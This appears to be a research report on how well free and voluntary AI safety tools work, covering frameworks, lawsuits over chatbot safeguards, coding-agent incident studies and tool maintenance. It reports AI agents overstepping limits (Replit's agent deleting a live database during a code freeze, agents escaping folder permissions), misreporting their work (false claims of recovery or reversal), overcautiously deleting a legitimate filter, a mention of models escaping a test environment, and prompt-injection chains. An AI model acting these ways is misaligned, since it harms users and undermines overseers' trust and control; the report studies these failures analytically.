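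A contract can make NIST's requests more like demands. If the supermarket supplied the chatbot to other shops, a customer could insist on a yearly shutdown test and the right to cancel after a failure. The supermarket would then lose money if it ignored NIST's requests, even though their wording would be the same.

### Shared language or a way to look safe?

Supporters of voluntary frameworks argue that they give organisations a common vocabulary, which laws and contracts can later adopt. NIST's influence on other documents is easy to find. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 safety measures from 13 frameworks and similar documents, and 203 of them came from NIST's generative AI profile, more than from any other document. Part of the reason may be that NIST splits its advice into many small actions.

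IBM has built NIST's recommended actions into a free tool that links risks to possible responses. The tool also matches the names that different organisations use for the same problem, such as IBM's "hallucination" and NIST's "confabulation" (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025, *AI Risk Atlas*). The researchers, who work at IBM, say that many business customers have used the company's list of risks to think about their systems. They don't say how many, or whether any customer changed a product.

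The vocabulary is still far from settled. Saeri and colleagues found that documents use "red teaming" for different activities by different people. One company might pay outside experts to attack its chatbot for a month, while another might have two employees briefly try some rude questions, and both could truthfully report having done red teaming.

Texas shows that a voluntary framework can find its way into law, and Colorado shows how quickly it can drop out again.

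Companies may also develop shared practices without waiting for governments. The Open Secure AI Alliance formed in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes the alliance's first proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Organisations would confidentially report security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. The alliance would warn those affected, look for safeguards that kept failing across its members, and base its recommendations on the findings.

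This proposal could supply some of the evidence that frameworks lack by connecting recommendations to actual failures. Confidentiality should make companies more willing to report, but would also make the conclusions harder for outsiders to check. The proposal was still open for comment in August, when the alliance had more than 120 members. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, although Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed some of that summer's most serious incidents.

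Critics argue that voluntary frameworks let organisations claim to be safe without changing anything. The wording of NIST's and OpenAI's documents shows that this is possible. Bagehorn and colleagues note that a company can record which risks don't apply to its system, to help show that it has a governance process. That is sensible if someone has thought about each risk, but a reader of the record may not be able to tell whether anyone has.

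In ISACA's figures, written policies are much more common than tested shutdown procedures. This is consistent with the critics' view, but also with organisations writing a policy first and putting it into practice over the next few years. The critics are right that a claim to follow a framework is poor evidence of safety, but they have much less evidence that the frameworks fail in organisations that take them seriously.

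### Comparing adopters with other organisations

None of these studies or polls compares outcomes at organisations that adopted a framework with those at similar organisations that didn't. When NIST published its framework in 2023, it left measuring the framework's effect to future work and encouraged users to evaluate their own results.

A randomised trial within one large company would be a fairer test than a comparison between companies. If 60 teams were about to launch AI products, the company could give 30 of them, chosen at random, a review based on NIST's functions and have the other 30 follow its usual process. Researchers could then count how many teams in each group changed a product or delayed or cancelled a launch. Independent testers could check the finished products for bias and other faults.

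The company would have to treat incident reports carefully. NIST asks organisations to track errors, so the teams with the review might report more errors even if their products were safer. A surprise drill would be a better measure, because researchers could time how long each team took to switch its system off.

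## When was a safety tool in place and people were still harmed?

The table lists five cases, drawn from lawsuits, company statements and users' bug reports, in which safeguards failed in products open to the public. It shows which of the five conditions (installation, coverage, detection, action and a changed outcome) failed in each case. Two of the safeguards, OpenAI's Moderation API and the filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion, are free for developers to use. Most of the others do similar jobs to free tools.

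| Product | Safeguard | Harm | What failed | Status of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Raine) | Classifier that scores messages for self-harm | A 16-year-old's suicide | Action, and detection of the last image | Mostly alleged, partly admitted |
| ChatGPT (Tumbler Ridge) | Automated detection, human review and a ban | Eight people killed, 27 wounded | Coverage of a second account, and a changed outcome | Mostly admitted |
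| Stable Diffusion | Image filter that users can remove | Sexual images of children | Installation, if the user removes the filter | Alleged by prosecutors, without a proven link to the filter |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Link to the correct policy | A customer overpaid by about C$650 | Coverage of factual errors | Found by a tribunal |
| Replit's coding agent | Instruction to change nothing, plus a rollback feature | A customer's live database deleted, then restored | Nothing enforced the instruction, but the rollback worked | Reported by the customer, deletion admitted |

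### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and uploaded image for risks such as self-harm and violence. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025. The parents say OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

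The total number of flags is weaker evidence than the number of very high scores. According to the complaint, Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. At that rate, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.5% would wrongly flag about 23 messages a week from somebody in no danger. The 23 messages that actually scored above 90% are much harder to dismiss as false positives, especially as the complaint also quotes messages in which Adam described suicide attempts and said he intended to die. A rule that sent an account to a human reviewer after several very high scores could have triggered a review many times.

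Detection seems to have failed on Adam's last photograph, which showed his preparations but scored 0% for self-harm, according to the complaint. A classifier that judges an image without the surrounding conversation can easily miss what the image means. The parents say that OpenAI could also analyse whole conversations and that doing so would have revealed the danger.

The plaintiffs contrast this with copyright, where ChatGPT refused to supply the full text of a book. That refusal shows OpenAI could make its product refuse requests when it wanted to. But the plaintiffs treat the moderation system and the model's training as one mechanism, and a refusal like that may come from the training.

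The model's training also had a weakness in long conversations. The complaint, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, says that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on a test of single-question requests for self-harm instructions. It scored 73.5% when the test used conversations with several turns. The second test may also have contained harder requests, so length might not explain the whole drop. But OpenAI admitted the general problem on the day the parents sued, writing that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

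OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's defence that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he used it. This defence is compatible with the parents' claim that no conversation was ever stopped. Suggesting help is a form of action, but repeating the suggestion is unlikely to be enough if it has already failed dozens of times.

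Nobody can know whether a stronger response would have saved him. Ending the chat might leave a suicidal teenager more isolated, and he could open another one. According to the complaint, a reasonable system would have not only ended the chat but also urged him to get help and alerted the authorities.

No court has decided who is right. The Superior Court of California's coordination order (2026) covers Raine and several similar cases. In August 2026, a judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). More of the evidence may become public, because OpenAI (2025) says it filed the chat transcripts under seal but the family has chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

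### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, an automated OpenAI system flagged a ChatGPT account for breaking the company's rules. Human reviewers examined it and OpenAI banned it, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that eight people were killed and 27 wounded.

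OpenAI has admitted its part in these events. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for contacting police. The system had worked by OpenAI's own rules, because it detected a violation, people reviewed it and OpenAI banned the account. But a ban only keeps someone off ChatGPT and isn't designed to prevent a shooting.

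The ban didn't fully achieve even that. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public.

O'Leary says that OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting accounts to police, because someone planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a chat. The company would report the same account today. VOCM reports that Sam Altman apologised to the town in April for the failure to alert police.

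British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that a single call to police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). A call would have given the police about eight months to act, but they would also have needed grounds to do something effective. Outsiders can't easily judge how alarming the shooter's messages were because, according to the province's attorney general, OpenAI would not hand them over (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

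Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, thinks the case shows the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). A legal duty to report threats would mean the company no longer decides whether to report them, but a low threshold could overwhelm the police with false alarms.

In another case, OpenAI did act before any known attack. A woman sued the company in April 2026, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI had suspended his account the day before and that the judge kept it blocked. OpenAI says it acted when it first heard of the situation, but her lawyer says it had refused to act for months. The block may have protected her, but the case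 doesn't prove that it did, since he could have used a different chatbot or done nothing.

### A filter that users can remove

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. The standard software included a filter that compared each finished image with a list of unwanted concepts and replaced close matches with a black square. Javier Rando and colleagues reverse-engineered the filter later that year and found that the list covered sexual content but not violence. Users running the model on their own computers could also turn the filter off by changing one setting.

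In May 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with making sexual images of children, alleging that he used Stable Diffusion to produce thousands of them. It is unclear whether he had removed the standard filter, and some people use versions of the model retrained for sexual content, so the case can't show that this filter would have stopped him. It still illustrates why a removable filter offers little protection against a determined user, who controls the computer, the model and the filter.

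The filter can still spare ordinary users from images they didn't ask for. But a safety tool is sure to stay on only when the person who might cause harm can't turn it off, as when a company runs Stable Diffusion on its own servers and keeps the filter on for all its customers.

### A customer-service chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline didn't accept claims after travel. The reply linked to a page with the correct policy.

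British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled in February 2024 that Air Canada had been negligent and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

The link was at best a partial safeguard, because it depended on the customer noticing a contradiction. The tribunal's decision doesn't describe any automated check on the chatbot's answers, so the case provides little evidence about how well guardrails work. But many guardrails would miss this kind of error, because a polite mistake about refunds falls outside the harm categories they usually cover. Catching it would require comparing each answer with the current policy.

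### A deleted database that came back

Replit sells an AI agent that builds and runs software. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying it out. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had permissions to delete the data.

By Lemkin's account, the agent then told him the data could not be recovered, but Replit's rollback feature restored it. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced stricter separation between test and live databases.

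This is the clearest of the five cases in which a tool limited harm. A rollback doesn't depend on detecting a dangerous command in advance, so it can work even when every detector has failed. Free version control software offers similar protection for code. But neither can undo the leak of a password or recall an email that has been sent. Such actions have to be stopped beforehand, in the way OneShield's bot held suspect contributions to InstructLab until a person had reviewed them.

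### Failures that recur in coding agents

Replit's case is one of many similar failures. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues that users had posted on the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding systems, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as real safety failures during ordinary work. The researchers also examined 185 papers on the risks of AI-written code to see which failures the papers had already covered. An incident could fall into more than one category.

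| What the agent did | Incidents (of 547) | Papers (of 185) |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 | 2 |
| Destroyed data, code or system files without permission | 134 | 0 |
| Got around an access control or permission limit | 100 | 0 |
| Lost track of earlier instructions or the state of the project | 89 | 1 |
| Claimed, without evidence, to have done something | 86 | 0 |
| Exposed passwords or other sensitive data | 44 | 13 |

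The 100 incidents in the third row are the closest to a safety tool failing, because a control or boundary was already in place. In one, an agent that was supposed to stay in one folder used a file path to get outside it and changed code in another project. The 221 broken instructions are different, because an instruction in a prompt is only a request and doesn't block any action.

False reports from an agent make the damage it causes harder to contain. One developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying existing code. It changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then wrongly reported that it had reversed the change. Comparing the files before and after would have exposed the error, but a user who relied only on the agent's report could have missed it.

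Safeguards occasionally caused the problem. In twelve incidents, an agent treated legitimate work as a violation. In one, a developer was working on a filter for offensive usernames, and the agent deleted the filter because the material triggered its safety rules.

The researchers rated 326 of the 547 incidents (60%) as high or critical in severity. A financial loss can count as critical. In one such incident, Claude Code set up an oversized cloud database and other unnecessary services, and the developer received a $2,400 bill six months later. A correctly sized environment would have cost about $30. Approval prompts often show a command without its price, so a person could approve every step and still get that bill.

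The study probably understates faults in guardrails. It started with 19 systems but excluded six agent frameworks because most complaints about them concerned the surrounding software, not the model. Sandboxes, permission rules and approval steps are part of that software. The study also didn't systematically record which safeguards each user had switched on, so it can't show whether sandboxed agents caused less damage.

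### Failures that recur in security advisories

Security advisories, which are public notices of software flaws, offer a view of the parts that Al Hasan and Biswas mostly left out. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) found 295 advisories on GitHub from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools. They set aside 35 about software with no real connection to language models and drew a random sample of 100 from the rest. Two people then sorted the sample using a standard list of ten risks.

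The largest group, 44 advisories, involved the supply chain, which is the outside models, data, plugins and other components that a product depends on. Twenty involved excessive agency, where a model has more power to act than it should. Eighteen involved prompt injection, 17 involved leaks of sensitive information, and 12 involved careless handling of a model's output. These groups overlap because 37 advisories had more than one label.

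Seven advisories involved prompt injection, careless output handling and excessive agency together. In this combination, an attacker plants an instruction, the model turns it into a tool call, and the program runs the call without checking it. Blocking any one of those steps could prevent the harm, so it makes sense to check tool calls even when the application already filters prompts.

The underlying programming errors were mostly of familiar kinds. Among all 295 advisories, the most common flaws let outsiders run their own code or commands. Several advisories in the sample concerned services that required no login, much like the exposed interface in hexstrike-ai. Ordinary security testing can find many of these faults without special knowledge of AI.

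Attackers appear much more often in the advisories than in the coding incidents, partly because different people write the two kinds of report. Security researchers look for ways to attack a program and publish an advisory when they find one, often before anyone has been harmed, while users post an issue after an agent has caused them a problem. Both studies still found that excessive permissions were a common problem, and this agreement is more persuasive than either study's percentages.

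### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

When a guardrail blocks a dangerous answer, usually nothing happens that anyone would report. The public record therefore consists mainly of failures. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = dangerous cases × share the tool fails to stop × share of failures that people report.

Two guardrails can have the same number of reported incidents even if one is excellent and the other is useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one guardrail faces 100,000 dangerous cases and stops 99.9% of them, so it misses 100. Another faces only 100 cases and stops none, so it also misses 100. If people report half of the failures, each guardrail has 50 reported incidents.

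Reporting is also uneven. A death is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit or a news story than a wrong answer about a refund. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, builds its entries from published material, such as O'Leary's letter in its entry on Tumbler Ridge, so it misses events that nobody writes about. The advisories also have gaps. Shifat and colleagues covered only disclosed flaws and found no advisory about misinformation in their sample. People don't normally file a security notice when a chatbot gets a policy wrong, so a mistake like Air Canada's would be missing.

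Monitoring can make a product look worse. The Raines can cite 377 flags because OpenAI scored the messages. A chatbot with no moderation would have produced no flags, so a lawsuit against its maker would contain less evidence of a missed warning. The parents also say they learned of ChatGPT's role only by searching their son's devices, so similar cases may have gone unnoticed.

Lawsuit counts are also hard to interpret. Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and private plaintiffs brought five more cases that week. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the states used the same lawyers and that their complaints share long identical passages. The eight complaints therefore don't represent eight independent investigations. OPB reports that most lawsuits over physical harm to chatbot users involve ChatGPT, but ChatGPT also has a very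 large number of users. Without knowing how many people use each chatbot, and for what, nobody can tell from the lawsuits whether ChatGPT is more dangerous than its rivals.

### Data that would give a rate

A company would need to count successes and failures among the same users over the same period. For a system like OpenAI's, that means publishing how many accounts the system flagged, how many a person reviewed, what action followed and how long it took. The company would also have to check a random sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how many cases the system missed.

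Such a sample has to be large, because serious cases are rare. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find no emergencies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Across 100 million conversations, that would be up to about 30,000 missed emergencies. Reviewers could learn more from the same effort by oversampling conversations that scored just below the threshold, then adjusting the estimate to account for this.

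Canada has asked for part of this information. Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026) reports that in March 2026, Canada's AI minister told OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to report it to police. If OpenAI published the results, they would show how many cases it didn't report under its old threshold but would report now. They wouldn't cover dangerous messages that the system never flagged, or show how many of the reported users would have hurt someone. meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reports that Canada's AI safety institute gained access to OpenAI's protocols in April and was preparing a report.

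Measuring whether an intervention changes outcomes also requires a comparison. Withholding help from some suicidal users for an experiment would be wrong, but a company could introduce a stronger response in stages, choosing at random which users get it first. It could then compare how many users in each group contact a helpline or continue to describe plans to harm themselves.

Coding agents would be easier to study, since companies can log every command. For every thousand sessions, companies could report how many destructive commands the agent proposed, how many a guardrail or person stopped, how many ran, and how many the user reversed. Separate figures for agents with and without a sandbox would be especially useful if both groups did similar work.

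No company has logs from image generators that people run at home. Researchers could measure how often developers who publish their code remove Stable Diffusion's filter by searching public projects for the setting that disables it. This would reveal almost nothing about people who remove the filter in private, who are the most likely to be making illegal images.

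## Who maintains a free tool after its release?

Safety tools need regular upkeep because the models they work with and the dangers they are meant to detect keep changing. Some tools have paid maintainers, but many depend on a small research team or on one company that can lose interest.

### Why safety tools go out of date

Like other software, a safety tool relies on outside components. Inspect Evals, the library of ready-made tests for Inspect, uses a Hugging Face component, and in 2025 a new version of that component stopped some of the tests from running. Arcadia Impact, which then maintained the library, described the problem in a funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors support individual projects. In the appeal, Arcadia Impact warned that such a change can also make a test behave differently without anyone noticing.

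New models can also break a tool. Inspect's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix, released on 31 October, for runs that failed when Inspect didn't recognise a new Claude model and the agent's tools changed. Without such fixes, a tool can fail when evaluators most want to test a new model.

Tests also lose value once their answers leak into training data, because later models can answer from memory. Memorisation makes a model look more dangerous than it is if the test measures hacking, and safer if it measures refusals. Keeping the questions private would help, but Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) point out in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* that outsiders have no standard way to run private tests without risking a leak.

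Attackers find new methods, so a tool last updated in 2019 tries only the attacks known in 2019. Language filters also become outdated as people invent new slurs and code words.

Updating a filter can make its new scores incomparable with its old ones. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores how toxic a comment is. Jigsaw retrained it without numbering the versions or announcing every change. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed. Version numbers would have let researchers see which scores they could compare. EleutherAI numbers each test in its evaluation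 harness and raises the number after any change that breaks comparison with earlier results.

### How many tools go inactive

Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, tracked 28 free tools that test how well models withstand attacks and unusual inputs. They called a tool active if its main code had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five were active, 22 were inactive, and the owner of one had archived it, making it read-only.

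The researchers estimated how long tools last with the Kaplan–Meier method, which can include tools that are still active. Whenever a tool goes inactive, the method multiplies the estimated share of survivors by

1 − (tools going inactive at that age) / (tools still under observation at that age).

A tool had an estimated 92% chance of being active after one year and a 30% chance after five. The median time to inactivity was 3.4 years. Since that includes the 180-day wait, the typical tool received its last change when it was about 2.9 years old.

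Similarly, a study of 61 free tools for detecting or reducing bias found that 53% became inactive within three years, though it defined "inactive" differently (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025, *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*).

A tool's popularity is a poor indicator of whether anyone still maintains it. The table lists the six robustness tools with the most GitHub stars.

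| Tool | Stars | First change | Last change | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 6,402 | 2016 | 2023 | Inactive |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 5,784 | 2017 | 2025 | Active |
| TextAttack | 3,348 | 2019 | 2025 | Inactive |
| Foolbox | 2,936 | 2017 | 2024 | Inactive |
| PromptBench | 2,771 | 2023 | 2024 | Archived |
| Torchattacks | 2,135 | 2019 | 2023 | Inactive |

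An inactive tool may still run. CleverHans could be adequate for repeating an experiment from 2022, but it would be a bad choice for testing whether a new model resists current attacks.

Only two of the 20 tools that started before 2023 were still active; the other three active tools were newer. Company backing may help keep a tool active. In the researchers' list, two of seven industry tools were active, compared with three of 20 academic ones, though their summary percentages imply slightly different group sizes. These numbers are tiny, but Mim and colleagues also found that projects with ties to industry or other non-academic organisations were maintained most steadily. Academic teams often have little reason to continue once they have published the paper or spent the grant.

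Neither study was designed to cover guardrails or evaluation harnesses, and only three of the 28 robustness tools were made for large language models. The studies also do not compare safety tools with ordinary software, so the view that safety tools age faster rests on the reasons above, not on a measured difference.

### The upkeep of Inspect Evals

AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, started Inspect Evals together. AISI announced the library in November 2024, although Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives the launch date as May 2024, which is when AISI released Inspect itself. The library had "dozens" of tests when it was announced, according to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*. It had more than 70 by July 2025, more than 90 by September 2025 and more than 120 by May 2026.

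Volunteers did much of the work of adding tests. Arcadia organised them into five-week groups, each with one manager and five to ten engineers, and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, paid for the coordination. The volunteers converted published tests to run in Inspect, then compared the scores with the original results and investigated any difference of more than 5%. According to Abbas and colleagues, these differences were fairly common because papers often leave out settings such as the temperature. To save money, volunteers often ran only 10–20% of a test, or $100 worth, which meant they might miss rare faults.

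Each new test added maintenance work, but the staff didn't grow to match. AISI had paid Arcadia to manage the library since January 2025. In its appeal that September, Arcadia said it had asked for funding for three full-time-equivalent staff, up from 1.5, but would get only 1.2 because of budget constraints and a new requirement to include VAT in the contract. It needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most bug reports and proposed changes on schedule, and expected to have fewer than 45.

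The AISI contract provided £53,000 for three months, and donors on Manifund added $50,000. AISI therefore supplied almost 60% of the total of about £90,000. That was roughly £1,000 for each of the 90 tests over the quarter, although some of the money was for improvements. Two of the donors, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo and the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, thought a larger funder should take over.

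On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. The maintainers gave two reasons. All the tests shared one package, so their components could conflict, and an update for one test could break another. The maintainers also couldn't check every submission thoroughly without putting off contributors and overloading themselves.

Authors now keep a test in their own repository and submit a short file that points to a specific version of it. Software checks that the code exists, and Claude reviews new entries for problems such as attempts to steal passwords. Most of the old quality checks no longer block a submission. The new system stops one test from breaking another, but it leaves repairs to the authors. If these tests follow the same pattern as the robustness tools, many authors will stop making repairs within a few years. Users will still be able to find the submitted version,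 but nobody will be responsible for repairing it when a new model or component breaks it.

For a while, anyone could still fix existing tests. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* encouraged people to use AI coding agents, as long as a person reviewed the code and personally answered comments from human maintainers. By 25 September, *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) carried a notice that the project accepts code changes only from pre-approved contributors. Everyone else can report a fault and upload logs showing it. The same notice appears in *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November.

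The notice gives no reason for the restriction, but a plausible one is the amount of AI-written code that maintainers now receive. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported in March that AI submissions were burdening popular projects and that maintainers of smaller ones feared they would be next. A month earlier, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) described tools for limiting outside contributions. An agent can write a fix in minutes, but a maintainer still has to work out whether it changes the test's scores. The request for logs fits this explanation, since maintainers can use a log to find the fault and write the fix themselves. But they might also have been short of staff or worried about malicious code.

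The library probably loses some useful help because of the restriction. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, one grant recipient describes spending seven months on Inspect and related projects instead of the planned two, and making 25 accepted changes to Inspect Evals. Someone so committed could presumably get approval, but a person with one small fix might not bother to ask.

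The library has also changed maintainers. Jay Bailey, its head of technology, mentioned a restructuring while Arcadia was still running it, and by September 2026 Generality Labs, a London non-profit, had taken over. Work has continued at a good pace, with the version number rising from 0.22 to 0.30 in two months. Inspect itself has separate developers, AISI and the company Meridian Labs.

### Withdrawal: Perspective API

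Jigsaw will switch off Perspective API on 31 December 2026. The service has been free since 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Its users have included *The New York Times*. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool and the company's interest in new problems. Jigsaw isn't offering users direct help with moving to a replacement.

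Perspective runs on Google's servers, so its users have no copy they can run themselves. A website that relies on it has to connect another filter and choose new thresholds, because a score of 0.7 may mean something different with the new filter. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, have advised users of its Perspective plugin to switch to its more general AI plugin.

Researchers will no longer be able to repeat measurements they made with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. They have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare a new filter with Perspective on those texts, but they won't be able to get Perspective scores for new ones.

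The replacements for Perspective have their own problems. Detoxify, the most popular open one, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's free moderation service covers more categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, much as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

Hartmann and colleagues asked Jigsaw to publish its models and annotation guidelines, and suggested that it could hand the project to another group. Meta handed Dynabench, a platform for testing models, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022.

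### Replacement: Vivaria

METR was still actively developing Vivaria, its own software for testing agents, in August 2024, according to METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024). It has since begun moving its work to Inspect. METR's *Vivaria* recommends Inspect for new projects and tells existing users that METR is winding down work on new features.

Vivaria's users are in a much better position than Perspective's. Vivaria still works and its code is public, so they can choose when to switch or maintain it themselves. METR also offers a free alternative, Hawk, which runs Inspect tests in the cloud and is included in Inspect's list of extensions.

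Having fewer harnesses avoids duplicated work, but it also means more evaluators share the same faults. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this risk for Inspect Evals, where an error in one test could affect many organisations' results.

### Sale: Promptfoo and Protect AI

Promptfoo is a free tool for testing and red teaming AI applications. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying the company behind the tool (eWeek, *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo to Strengthen AI Agent Security*, 2026). In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, reported 130,000 active developers a month and promised that the tool would remain open source. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents.

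In June, Promptfoo was still open source, but OpenAI (2026) was winding down another of its products, the hosted testing service Evals, and recommended that users move to Promptfoo. OpenAI instructs them to rebuild each test by hand and check the new scoring before relying on it, because the two systems may give different scores.

The sale of Promptfoo to OpenAI creates a conflict of interest, since companies can use the tool to compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals. Open code reduces the risk of unfair tests because outsiders can inspect it and develop their own version, though they would still need someone to maintain that version.

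Protect AI, which made LLM Guard and one of the prompt-injection detectors that Mozilla.ai tested, also changed owners in 2025, when Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, bought it. People who had downloaded the free tools could keep using them, but official updates now depend on Palo Alto Networks.

### Paying for long-term upkeep

Hartmann and colleagues want shared tools to have several funders, so that losing one slows the work instead of ending it. They acknowledge that no lasting model for this exists yet. Grants usually end long before a tool stops needing repairs, and academics get little credit for maintenance.

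One option is to give the tool to a foundation. IBM contributed the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to a part of the Linux Foundation in 2020, and it is one of the two older robustness tools that were still active in January. The toolbox was already popular, so the foundation may not be the reason it stayed active. Even so, its closed bug reports and requests had taken an average of 173 days to resolve.

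ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that builds and maintains free safety software. It launched in February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years, from foundations and from companies including OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. One of its tools is Osprey, which Discord built to investigate abuse on its platform. ROOST's budget is far larger than that of Inspect Evals and comes from several sources, which is close to what Hartmann and colleagues recommend. But some of the funders also make or use the tools, and they could lose interest at the same time.

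Red Hat's asago spreads the work among organisations. Besides the partners mentioned earlier, it started with IBM Research, Brave Software, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and several others. It is meant to link existing tools and automate much of the approval work that staff now do by hand, from reading a company's policies to recommending fixes.

So far, Red Hat has released the component that reads policies and a tool for testing agents against prompt injection. It named no outside users or budget in its announcement, so asago's partners have yet to show that they will maintain the project. They will also depend on the upkeep of every tool that asago connects, and a change in any of them could break the system.

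## Which lessons from software security apply?

Software security has had free tools for much longer than AI safety, and researchers have measured how people use some of them across millions of websites. That evidence applies to AI safety only where the same mechanism operates in both fields. For example, developers tend to leave default settings alone, whether they are configuring a web server or a guardrail. The strength of modern encryption doesn't carry over, because rewording a message often gets it past a content filter but doesn't help anyone break a cipher.

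### Free certificates and browser warnings

HTTPS encrypts a website's traffic, so somebody on the same wifi network can't read or alter it. To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, in which a trusted organisation confirms that the server belongs to the site's domain name.

Certificates used to be expensive and difficult to set up. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) report in *Let's Encrypt* that in 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a single domain. Installation often took more than an hour, and administrators had to repeat the work whenever a certificate expired. In a 2013 study that they cite, only 45% of certificates were correctly configured.

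Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automatic. A program on the web server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt requires it to show that it controls the site, usually by placing a particular file there. If the file appears, Let's Encrypt issues the certificate, which the program installs and later renews. The certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage administrators to automate renewal rather than repeat it by hand.

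A low price alone had not been enough. Another company, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but it charged to revoke them. That became a problem in 2014, when a flaw called Heartbleed forced many sites to revoke theirs. Aas and colleagues argue that a certificate service needs to be both free and automated, because nobody could afford to issue millions of free certificates by hand.

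Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that the share of Chrome page visits using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off. Figures from Firefox are lower. The Internet Security Research Group (2025), which runs Let's Encrypt, puts the worldwide share at below 30% before the service launched and around 80% now. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as company intranets and home routers, for which certificates are still hard to get. Leaving these out raises Chrome's figure on Linux from 84% to nearly 97%.

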